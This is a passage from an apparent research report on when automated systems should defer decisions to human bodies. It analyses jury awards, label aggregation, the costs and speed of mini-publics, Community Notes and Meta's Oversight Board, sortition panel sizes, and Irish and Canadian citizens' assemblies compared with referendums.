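Another test is to change the form of the question. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, found that people largely agreed, across race, age, education, wealth and gender, on how severely to punish a defendant when they answered on a scale from 0 to 6. Their answers in dollars were erratic. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports the same contrast, with erratic dollar awards from "synthetic juries" as well as from individuals.

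Deliberation made the dollar awards less predictable. In a study of more than 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that it made large awards much larger and small awards smaller. This may be the same hardening that Hu and colleagues saw. Hardening makes a yes-or-no verdict more repeatable, because the majority grows, but pushes dollar awards further apart. A system that needs a dollar amount from a jury might do better to ask for a rating and convert it with a fixed table, though someone would have to write the table.

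Organisers can also ask participants afterwards whether they endorse the result. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote statements to represent participants' opinions, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali reply that people would be harder to please if more were at stake, and that participants might have preferred statements they never saw.

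A town can check whether a system's forecasts of verdicts are calibrated by comparing them with the panels' decisions. It has to send some cases to panels at random even when the system is confident, or it won't learn whether that confidence is justified.

Forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose half of a town's residents drive, and the system gives every resident a 70% chance of supporting a closure. If 50% of drivers and 90% of the others support it, the average is right, but the forecast is off by 20 percentage points for each group. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, train models to be calibrated within groups that share values. Their method outperformed existing ones on several datasets, including one of toxic chatbot conversations.

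### Inferring a hidden answer from disagreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how accurate people are without an answer key. The method was developed for patients' records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The calculation can start from the majority answer for each patient. It then estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

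The result can differ from the majority's verdict. Suppose the method estimates that one doctor is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and that half of all patients have a certain disease. If the first doctor reports the disease and the other two don't, there is about an 89% chance that the patient has it.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model assumes each case has one true label and that observers' answers are independent once that label is fixed. The independence assumption fails for the same reason as Condorcet's. If all three doctors learned the same mistake from a textbook, their agreement looks like accuracy. The assumption of a single true label is a more serious problem for a town, because the calculation will produce a "true" answer even if none exists.

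Suppose the same 600 residents outvote the other 400 on every local question, sometimes for a proposal and sometimes against. If Dawid and Skene's method started from the majority view, it would count each vote from the 400 as evidence for the option that voter rejected.

*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) replaces the single hidden label with a hidden distribution of opinions. Each person's honest view is drawn from that distribution, but they may report it wrongly. If 60% of residents favour a closure and everyone has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box, about 59% of the ballots will be in favour, and the aim is to recover the 60%. This suits a divided town much better than a single label does. But somebody still has to choose a rule, such as a simple majority or a two-thirds majority, to turn a 60–40 split into a decision.

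*Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) also gives a practical reason to keep the disagreement, citing evidence that models can perform better when their training data preserve it. Gordon and colleagues preserved it in jury learning by predicting each rater's judgment separately. However, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that answers to subjective questions also contain noise, so not every disagreement is a difference of opinion.

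*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to tell noise from real division. It splits disagreement into parts that come from the item, the person answering, the occasion, and the relation between person and item. If residents change their answers from week to week, much of a 60–40 split may be noise, and asking again would help. If each resident gives the same answer every time, the division is real and more answers won't remove it. According to the paper, this method cannot determine whether a model should learn the consensus or the range of views.

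### The value of being asked

Lazar and Manuali argue that democratic procedures have purposes besides finding out the answer, which is the only reason for asking considered so far. They list six values. Three matter in themselves: equal standing, authorising and holding to account those who exercise power, and taking part in political life. The other three matter for their effects: democracy helps people with opposed interests to live together, lets them change one another's minds, and draws on what many people know.

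They apply this list to proposals for language models that would vote on people's behalf by predicting their preferences. They assume that the models work well and grant that these proxies might represent people more faithfully than politicians do. But they argue that nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine, and that people whose votes are extrapolated from their earlier opinions have no chance to change those opinions by meeting opponents. The losing side also has less reason to accept the result, because nobody can inspect how a language model reached its output, whereas anyone can understand a majority vote and see that it went against them.

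Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions, but they would welcome the models' help with informal public debate, such as in finding information. They accept that democratic values matter much less for a chatbot's manners than for the state's coercive power. Some of their other objections, such as that models make errors when summarizing long documents, are based on models from 2024 or earlier and probably apply less to current ones. Their argument about voting proxies doesn't depend on those errors.

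The deferral rule already covers part of the argument. If discussion would change residents' minds or produce a new proposal, a forecast based on their earlier opinions is more likely to be wrong, which the rule counts as a higher chance of misprediction. That chance does not account for equal standing, authorisation and participation, which residents lose even when the forecast is perfect.

A defender of the rule can reply that these benefits belong in the calculation too. Let v be the value of being asked, in the same units as the query cost c. If the system gives the likeliest verdict a probability of p, it should ask when

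1 − p > c − v.

Suppose p is 0.9 and c is 0.15. If v is 0, the system should decide alone, because its 0.1 chance of mispredicting the verdict is less than the 0.15 cost of asking. If v is 0.08, the net cost of asking falls to 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so the system should ask. If v is greater than c, the system should ask even when it is certain of the verdict.

This works best if people gain v simply by being asked. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, provide evidence that they don't. They studied mini-publics, small groups of citizens chosen at least partly by lot to study and discuss a question. When a decision process involved a mini-public, people judged it fairer and were more willing to accept a decision they disliked. But these benefits largely disappeared when the final decision went against the mini-public's recommendation.

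Much of v may therefore come from deferring to the panel rather than from querying it. If a system keeps the decision and follows the panel only half the time, a v of 0.08 shrinks to about 0.04. The net cost of asking is then 0.11, and asking is no longer worthwhile. The study measured perceived legitimacy, which is easier to put into a formula than actual legitimacy.

A single value of v also treats all questions alike. The rule sends close questions to a vote and lets the system decide the predictable ones, which a permanent minority always loses. Its members may most need a hearing when the system is surest of the result. The town could set a higher v for those questions, but whoever pays for the votes has a reason to keep it low.

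The reply is also limited because any finite v implies that a sufficiently expensive vote should not be held. That is acceptable for street closures, which councils often decide without a ballot. Few people would accept it for a general election, however sure forecasters were of the winner and however much the polling stations cost, because the winner's right to govern comes from the vote.

A town could handle the two kinds of decision differently by voting on the deferral rule. Residents would list the matters that must always go to a vote and let the system weigh costs on the rest. Like the two people who bet on the coin, they would have agreed to a procedure whose result might go against them. They could later withdraw the system's authority, but they would still give up the chance to argue each case before it was decided.

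## Records of how fast and how costly collective bodies are

A town that weighs a vote against its query cost needs a realistic figure for that cost. The examples so far have used invented figures, which can be replaced with records from three kinds of body: mini-publics, the volunteers who rate Community Notes on the social network X, and the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

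### Mini-publics

In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė analyses the OECD's records of mini-publics in its member countries from 1986 to October 2019. Chwalisz reports in the same work that members met for an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. The records exclude the quickest processes, those with less than a full day of face-to-face discussion.

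Preparation usually takes longer than the meetings. About half of the organisers needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and almost all needed at least five weeks. A town should therefore expect to wait about four months between deciding to ask a panel and getting its answer.

Citizens' juries, the most common type, have about 35 members on average, and full citizens' assemblies about 90. Costs vary much more than sizes do. Climate Assembly UK brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions. Its budget was about £520,000. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members and cost about €5.4 million, nearly seven times as much per member.

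At the British assembly's cost per member per day, a panel of 35 that met for 3.7 days would cost about £50,000. That is probably too low for a town, because some expenses, such as recruiting members and briefing speakers, hardly shrink with the size of the panel. Budgets also omit the part of the query cost that members bear themselves. In the OECD's records, organisers paid members or covered their expenses only 57% of the time. The OECD argues that permanent arrangements for such panels let governments take more hard decisions at lower cost.

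### How Community Notes reaches a verdict

Community Notes adds short corrections to misleading posts on X. Volunteers write the notes, and AI systems have also written them since September 2025. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main calculation. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

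μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, f_u and f_n, are positions on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. If the two are on the same side, the last term is positive and accounts for part of the rating. The term i_n is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

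Suppose raters on one side have a viewpoint of 1 and those on the other −1, everyone's usual rating is 0.4, and 90% of the people who rate two notes are on the first side.

| | First side's rating | Second side's rating | Plain average | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A plain average ranks note A, which one side loves and the other rejects, slightly above note B, but the calculation X calls bridging ranks note B higher.

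However, note B also needs enough ratings. The software in effect starts every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, to avoid verdicts based on a handful of people. After k real ratings, i_n is k/(k + 9) of the value those ratings alone would give. Note B would therefore need 72 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note whose ratings alone would give 0.6 would need 18.

Many notes never get that many ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only the 0.40 test and found that a third would have passed with enough further ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day. Unlike in the queue model, where a question waits until a reviewer is free, raters choose which notes to rate, so a note they overlook may never get a verdict.

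### After AI systems began writing notes

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.8 million notes from before the change. Only 11.5% reached agreement on publication. The median time was 6.2 hours from writing a note to a "helpful" verdict, and 15.3 hours from the original post to its first helpful note. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took far longer than the rest.

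*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) covers the next seven months, to March 2026. Raters approved 18.0% of AI-written notes, 8.9% of human-written notes, and 9.6% of all notes. The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, so raters were no faster than before.

Studies of health notes show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for the verdict. In *Better with Experience* (2026), the first wait had fallen to between 6.1 and 7.1 hours, depending on the type of post, but the second was still between 6.4 and 7.3 hours. The samples differ, but AI would plausibly reduce the time it takes to write a note without reducing the time it takes to rate it.

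The number of ratings has hardly grown either. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%. Yet Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in about a year. This suggests that the same amount of rating now leads to more notes being shown.

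Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, describe one way to save that time. Their AI system, the Community Writer, drafted notes for about 240,000 posts over 28 days in June 2026. Several filters, called rejectors, then discarded drafts that raters were unlikely to approve. The system submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, and raters approved about 3,600. It also deletes a note after as few as three ratings if approval looks unlikely, much as a system might withdraw a question from a slow panel. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but used only 22% of the ratings.

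The early advantage of AI-written notes may not last. DiResta and two co-authors (2026) report in *Briefing* that by autumn 2026, raters were approving about 9% of notes from X's own AI accounts, counting deleted ones. The comparison with human notes is not quite fair, because AI systems can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while about 18% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading.

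DiResta also found that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes shown in September. Raters still decide whether each note appears, but a collective body can keep the final decision and still lose much of its influence over which questions it considers.

Laprevotte proposes using past verdicts to reduce the number of ratings needed. X would show a note once its ratings were at least as strong as those of several notes it had already shown, on eight measures of support and opposition. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule showed 35,945 that X had not, and a sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's method showed. But the rule missed a quarter of the notes X had shown, and where both methods agreed, it was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

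### The Oversight Board

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after Meta removes a post or leaves one up. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight referrals from Meta. The Board issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Of these, 32 were standard, two were expedited, and 31 were summary decisions, which the Board uses when Meta has already reversed itself.

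The Board picks its own cases. It favours those that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, and in 2024 it concentrated on elections. Its rulings on posts bind Meta. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may reject them.

The rules of Meta's Oversight Board set a target of 90 days for a standard case, but some matters take longer. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta listed the Board's first review of account bans among the developments of late 2025. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported the outcome on June 4, 2026, so the review took at least about five months.

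The annual report mentions that Meta added $30 million to the Board's trust to fund the Board through 2027, but it does not give the Board's yearly spending. If the Board spends between $10 million and $30 million a year, each decision costs between about $150,000 and $460,000. These figures overstate the cost of the rulings, because the same money also pays for policy advice and research.

### When each body is worth asking

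The table compares the three. Its last row uses the error rates from the report's first example, where asking lowers the chance of error from 20% to 5%, so for asking to be worthwhile, an error must cost at least the query cost divided by 0.15.

| | Community Notes | Oversight Board | Mini-public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per year | About 100,000 | 65 | 2 or 3 per organiser |
| Time to a verdict | About 6 hours | 3 to 5 months or more | About 4 months |
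| Cost per verdict | About $220 | $150,000 to $460,000 | $70,000 to $6 million |
| Smallest error worth asking about | About $1,500 | $1 million to $3 million | $470,000 to $40 million |

The figures for Community Notes come from Purnell's data and include both favourable and unfavourable verdicts. Purnell assumes a rating takes 1.5 minutes and a volunteer's time is worth $15 an hour. X doesn't pay the raters, so they bear the $220 cost. The figure for mini-publics is based on the assumption that an organiser finishes one panel before starting the next.

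The last row leaves out the harm done by delay, which is severe for Community Notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that notes appear about 15 hours after the post on average, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If the note can help only the remaining 20%, the post has to do about $7,500 of harm in total before a verdict is worth the raters' time. Very few posts do that much harm, but a viral health hoax might.

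None of these bodies could keep up with an automated system that deferred even a tiny share of its decisions. At Facebook's 60 billion posts a month, a system that deferred decisions on one post in a million would send out 720,000 cases a year. That is seven times as many as Community Notes settles in a year, and the Oversight Board would need about 11,000 years to decide them.

An expensive decision is much easier to justify if it sets a rule for many cases. On the Board's recommendation, Meta began letting people avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started the exercise over three months in early 2025. Even if the recommendation cost as much as the most expensive decision in the table, that would be about 15 cents per user. A mini-public could similarly be good value if a town asked it for a policy on street closures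 instead of a ruling on one street. The automated system could then decide which streets the policy covers.

### Whether the right cases arrive

These records cover only the cases that the bodies received, which may not have been the cases that most needed them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that Instagram's version of Community Notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

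Some questions put to the raters never get an answer. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed. A bridging rule gives a verdict when the two sides agree, so it is least likely to settle the disputes for which a town might most want a collective body. Failing to reach a verdict also has an effect, because the rumour stays up without a correction.

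The Oversight Board's cases depend on who appeals. A third of its appeals in 2024 came from the United States and Canada, compared with 7% from Central and South Asia, although India alone has more Facebook users than the United States. People also appeal mainly when they think the platform was wrong, so the outcomes of appeals do not measure how often platforms are wrong overall. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

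To find out how many important cases it misses, a body would have to review some at random. Estimating an error rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 cases. At their present rates, Community Notes would get through that many in less than two days and the Oversight Board in almost six years.

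## Comparisons of polls and citizens' panels with full votes

A town that can't afford a vote on every street closure could ask a sample of residents and treat their answer as a forecast of the vote. The forecast can go wrong in three ways. The people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. If members study and discuss the question, they may reach views that other residents don't share. The draw may also pick too many people from one side by chance, which is the only one of these errors that a larger sample reduces.

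### Chance in the draw

Suppose 55% of the public favours a measure, and a random panel of 100 votes on it without discussion. On average, 55 members will vote in favour, but the number typically varies by about 5 between panels. About 13% of panels will have a majority against the measure, and another 5% will split evenly. The table gives the chance of a majority against for other levels of support and sample sizes.

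| Public support | Panel of 35 | Panel of 100 | Poll of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| 55% | 28% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 11% | 2% | Almost 0 |

A small panel is therefore least reliable on close questions, which are the ones a system has most reason to ask about. To bring the chance of a wrong majority down to 1%, a sample needs about 540 people if public support is 55% and about 2,200 if it is 52.5%, because halving the majority's lead roughly quadruples the required sample.

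### How large a panel has to be

Many panels face questions with more than two answers, such as how to divide a budget among several projects. It is then less obvious what it means for a panel to resemble the public. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, measure the resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. (Sortition is the practice of choosing decision makers by lot.)

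Each person has a position on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how much they like a proposal. The distance between the public and the panel is the smallest average amount that members of the public would have to move along the scale for their distribution to match the panel's. If 55% of the public is at 1 and 45% at 0, while the panel splits evenly between 1 and 0, then 5% of the public would have to move from 1 to 0, so the distance is 0.05.

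Comparing averages would miss some differences that this measure detects. If half the public is at 0 and half at 1, while every panel member is at 0.5, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.5.

Brustle and colleagues call a panel ε-representative if the distance is at most ε. They proved that a random panel is ε-representative on ℓ different characteristics at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if its size is at least some constant times

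(1/ε²) · (log ℓ + log(1/δ)).

Halving the allowed error quadruples the required panel size, while adding characteristics or requiring more certainty has a much smaller effect. Population size does not appear in the formula, so a country does not need a larger panel than a town.

The theorem shows how panel size should grow, but it is a poor guide to how many people to invite. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the gap between the panel's share in favour and the public's. For a 95% chance that this gap is within 10 percentage points, the standard sampling formula requires about 96 people. It requires about 385 for 5 points and 1,540 for 2.5. The inequalities in the proof would require about 19,000 for 5 points, because they cover any characteristic and could be tighter.

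For budgets, Brustle and colleagues score each person's dissatisfaction from 0 to 1 and assume that it changes gradually as money moves between projects. The required panel size grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects and to 1/ε². If ε is 0.05 and the panel's budget leaves its members, on average, at most 0.03 more dissatisfied than the best budget for them would, then the public's expected dissatisfaction is at most 0.08 above its minimum.

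The 0.03 is an assumption that the panel decides well for its own members, and nothing in the theorem supports the idea that discussion achieves this. If a forceful member talks the others into a bad budget, adding members to the panel does not restore the guarantee.

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) makes the stronger assumption that a panel always picks the option that is best for its members. It finds that the necessary panel size depends on the number of options and the accuracy required, and again not on the size of the population. But a randomly drawn panel can still choose badly. In the paper's example with three options, the best has a total cost to the population of 39, yet one possible panel of two people would choose an option with a cost of 101. A different selection method limits how bad the worst panels' choices can be, but the organiser has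 to know where everyone stands on whatever matters to the decision.

### Who agrees to take part

These theorems also assume that everyone selected by lot will attend. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2–5% of people are willing to take part. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households, reaching about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Highly educated, older and urban people volunteered at higher rates.

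Organisers usually respond with quotas for features such as age, gender and region. Quotas control the numbers only for the groups listed, so a panel can have the right number of women and of young people but hardly any young women. Flanigan and colleagues instead correct for each person's probability q of volunteering by making a volunteer's chance of selection proportional to 1/q.

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, and 4% of people in the first volunteer when invited, compared with 1% in the second. If the town invites 10,000 people from each group, it gets 400 volunteers from the first and 100 from the second. A simple draw of 100 members would give the first group about 80 seats. The correction instead gives each volunteer from the first group a 12.5% chance of selection and each volunteer from the second a 50% chance, so each group gets 50 seats on average. Everyone invited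 then has the same overall chance of a seat, 0.5%, because 4% of 12.5% equals 1% of 50%.

Organisers can't observe q directly because they know nothing about the people who ignore the letter. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the volunteers with a general survey of the population. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of the volunteers, its members must have volunteered at half the average rate. In a simulation based on the British data, the selection method then in use gave some people less than half their fair chance of being selected and others about 1.3 times theirs. The corrected method brought everyone close to an equal chance.

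The correction works only for characteristics that the organisers have recorded, and interest in the subject may be the hardest to correct for. Only four of the British volunteers described themselves as not at all concerned about climate change, while a proportional panel would have needed six or seven. Flanigan and colleagues left this characteristic out of their main analysis because weighting could not make up for the missing volunteers. They conclude that the organisers should have sent many more invitations.

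If the bias that remains after weighting is large enough to reverse the majority, a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong result. Suppose 47% of the public supports a measure, but 53% of the people willing to serve do. A panel of 100 drawn from those willing to serve will have a majority in favour about 69% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 about 97% of the time. Refusals also bias ordinary polls, though probably less, because a poll takes a few minutes and an assembly takes several weekends.

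### Panels whose proposals went to a vote

Ireland and the Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario have held full votes on questions that a citizens' panel had already considered. British Columbia's assembly recommended the single transferable vote, under which people rank candidates in districts with several seats. Ontario's recommended a mixed system, in which extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which voted on same-sex marriage, was one-third politicians, while the other panels consisted of ordinary citizens.

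| Proposal | Panel in favour | Voters in favour | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, new voting system (2005) | 95% | 58% | 7 months |
| British Columbia, same system again (2009) | 95% | 39% | 4.5 years |
| Ontario, new voting system (2007) | 92% | 37% | 6 months |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage (2015) | 79% | 62% | 25 months |
| Ireland, abortion (2018) | 64% | 66% | 13 months |
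| Ireland, family amendment (2024) | 98.9% | 32.3% | 35 months |
| Ireland, care amendment (2024) | 80.9% | 26.1% | 35 months |

The panels favoured the proposal in all seven cases, and a majority of voters agreed in three. Always predicting "yes" would have been just as accurate. The size of a panel's majority was also a poor guide to support among voters. Except on abortion, support was 17 to 67 points higher in the panels than among voters. Chance can't explain gaps this large. If 32% of the public supports a proposal, fewer than 1 in 1,000 random panels of 100 people will have a majority in favour.

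### Why the abortion vote matched so well

Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the closeness of the assembly's 64% and the public's 66% a "striking correlation". Some of that closeness was luck, because even if selection is unbiased and nobody changes their mind, a random panel of 100 from a public that is 66% in favour comes within two points of 66% only about 40% of the time.

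The match also depends on which of the assembly's votes we compare with the referendum. The 64% was for allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% had opposed keeping the constitutional ban as it stood in an earlier ballot. The referendum was about replacing that ban with a power for parliament to legislate, so the 87% is arguably the closer equivalent, and it is 21 points above the referendum result. The argument for using the 64% is that the government had promised a specific law if the referendum passed, so people knew roughly what they were voting for.

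Glennon gives other reasons why voters backed this assembly's conclusion in a national referendum. The assembly had studied abortion as a separate topic and produced a detailed plan, a parliamentary committee had broadly endorsed the plan, and much of the public already wanted change.

### How the wording changed before the 2024 votes

Ireland's constitution of 1937 still refers to a woman's "life within the home" and commits the state to "endeavour to ensure" that economic necessity does not force mothers to neglect their duties there. It also gives special protection to families based on marriage. In April 2021, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality voted to change both provisions, but the government put different proposals to voters.

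| | What the assembly recommended | What voters saw |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | The state "shall strive to support" the care that family members give one another |
| Family | Protect private and family life, including outside marriage | Recognise families based on marriage or on "other durable relationships" |

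The parliamentary Joint Committee on Gender Equality stayed close to the assembly's proposal on care. Its report, *Unfinished Democracy* (2022), called for a referendum in 2023 on the committee's own wording, which, as Glennon notes, kept the duty to take reasonable measures and covered care outside the family. The government then weakened the duty and limited it to care within families. It also did not explain what either amendment would change in law or policy.

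In a survey for the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care*, 38% of those who voted against the family amendment gave the poor definition of "durable relationships" as their main reason, and 32% said the wording was confusing or unclear. Of those who voted against the care amendment, 24% said its wording was unclear.

The care vote therefore can't show that the public rejected the assembly's proposal. The members had voted 80.9% to 19.1% for a binding duty over a milder text that only recognised the value of care. Nobody asked them about "strive", so their votes are no evidence of how they would have voted in the referendum.

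The assembly's wording might also have failed. The political scientist Michael Gallagher, in *Post referendum reflections*, argues that simply deleting the reference to mothers' duties would have had strong prospects, and that adding other issues was "a recipe for rejection". Only 15.7% of the assembly's members preferred deletion without replacement. If Gallagher is right, the assembly passed over the version that the public was most likely to accept. He also suspects that panels on almost any area of policy will conclude that the government should spend more, because they don't face the trade-offs. However, this assembly's members did write to parliament that they would pay higher taxes if necessary.

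The assembly's near-unanimous votes also overstate how much agreement a new question would have produced. According to the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality (2023), members cut more than 500 possible recommendations to 45, amending the drafts as they went. An item reached the final ballot only after a majority had agreed to include it. This is a sensible way to write proposals, but a final vote of 98.9% then measures support for a text that the voters had helped to choose.

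### Electoral reform in Canada

British Columbia's 2005 vote shows that a panel can agree with most voters and still fail to predict the result. The panel's proposal won 58% of the vote but failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. Four years later, support for the same proposal had dropped to 39%. The panel's recommendation had not changed, so a forecast of public support based on it would have been roughly right in 2005 but badly wrong in 2009.

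However, the ballot paper had changed: in 2005, people voted yes or no on a new system described as the assembly's recommendation, while in 2009 they chose between the old system and the new one. Some people may have voted yes in 2005 because they trusted the assembly. When voters follow a panel's recommendation, its influence accounts for part of the match between panel and public, so the match would overstate how well the panel could predict a vote by people who had never heard of it.

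Researchers can study this influence by asking voters what they knew about the panel. Yukon University describes such a survey after a vote in the Yukon, a territory in northern Canada, and mentions similar surveys in British Columbia and Ontario. The Yukon's citizens' assembly recommended a system in which voters rank candidates, and its report reached the legislature in October 2024. A year later, 10,186 of 18,130 voters, or 56%, backed the change, according to unofficial results in The Canadian Press' *Electoral reform not priority, despite vote* (2025).

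The Yukon vote was not binding, and the incoming premier did not promise to act on it. In April 2026, members of the assembly were still urging the government to respect the result (CKRW, 2026). In terms of deferral models, the government had queried both a panel and an electorate but kept the decision for itself.

### Informed opinion and actual opinion

A mismatch between a panel and a vote does not by itself show that the panel failed. In Brustle and colleagues' summary, the political scientist James Fishkin argues that an assembly should approximate the decision the whole population would reach if everyone deliberated. A panel that does this perfectly will mispredict the vote whenever deliberation would change the public's decision.

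Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after its members study and discuss a question, as South Korea did in 2017 over two unfinished nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. Asking people twice helps to separate the sources of error. Suppose a town obtained these figures on a proposed street closure:

| Group | In favour |
|---|---|
| All residents | 40% |
| Residents willing to join a panel | 46% |
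| Panel members before their first meeting | 50% |
| Panel members after their last meeting | 62% |

The panel's final vote is 22 points above current public support. Willingness to take part accounts for 6 of those points, chance in the draw for 4, and study and discussion for 12. If study and discussion would also move the other residents by 12 points, informed support in the town would be 52%. The panel's vote would then overstate informed support by 10 points but still correctly predict the winner of an informed vote, while a perfectly accurate poll of current opinion would not.

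With only the first and last figures, the town could not tell this case from one in which the panel consisted of enthusiasts who learned nothing. Even with all four figures, it has to assume that the other residents would react as the panel members did. One-sided briefings or pressure within the group could also cause a 12-point shift, and it would then be misleading to call the result informed opinion.

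An ordinary poll is meant to measure the opinions people actually hold, so it is the right tool for predicting a vote. It also costs far less than a panel. But opinion can change during a campaign. Polls showed both Irish amendments ahead in the weeks before the 2024 referendums, and Gallagher writes that the margin of defeat took everyone by surprise. To give a useful forecast, a poll has to come shortly before the vote and use the exact wording on the ballot.

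A poll also has to reach the people who will actually vote, because one that accurately measured the views of all adults could still get the result wrong. Turnout in 2024 was about 44%, so most of the electorate took no part in the full vote. Gallagher calculates that only one in seven of those entitled to vote supported the family amendment, and one in nine the care amendment.

A town therefore has to decide, before it asks anyone, whether the system should do what residents would vote for now or what they would want on reflection. A panel that has spent four days studying the question is a biased source for the current vote. Polling more people, even a million, would not fix a poll's error in measuring what they would want on reflection. If the town decides afterwards, it can excuse any wrong forecast by a panel by saying that the members knew more than the voters.

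### The few recommendations that reach voters

Governments choose which of a panel's recommendations to put to a vote. The Irish assembly on gender equality made 45 recommendations, three of which concerned the constitution. The government held referendums on altered versions of two, but not on the third, an explicit guarantee of gender equality that 96.6% of the assembly's members had supported. Ireland needs a referendum to change its constitution but not to pass ordinary laws, so most panel recommendations can't be compared with a public vote.

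This selection could distort the comparison in either direction. A government that wants to win may put popular proposals to a vote, which would make panels look like better predictors than they are. Or it may act directly on uncontroversial proposals and leave the divisive ones to voters, which would make panels look worse. In every vote in the table, the panel had recommended a change, so these cases cannot show how often the public would have approved something that a panel rejected.

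A town could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of its panels' conclusions to put to a vote, including recommendations to leave things as they are. It would have to use the panel's own wording on the ballot and poll residents just before each vote, so that it could compare both the panel's conclusion and the poll with the result. It would also need many votes, because even if panels matched the result in 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

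## Tests of language models as stand-ins for a public

A town would have to pay for many panels and many full votes to compare the two. A language model can write a panel's entire discussion in minutes for very little money, so some researchers have proposed consulting simulated citizens first.

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023), then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed having language models stand in for people to settle questions of value that come up in a chatbot's conversations, such as how to reply to someone who asks about abortion. An AI company would collect such questions and pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants to look up facts. It would record the discussions and use them to train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. When a new question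 came up, copies of the model with different backgrounds would deliberate, and a procedure such as a vote would turn their views into an answer.

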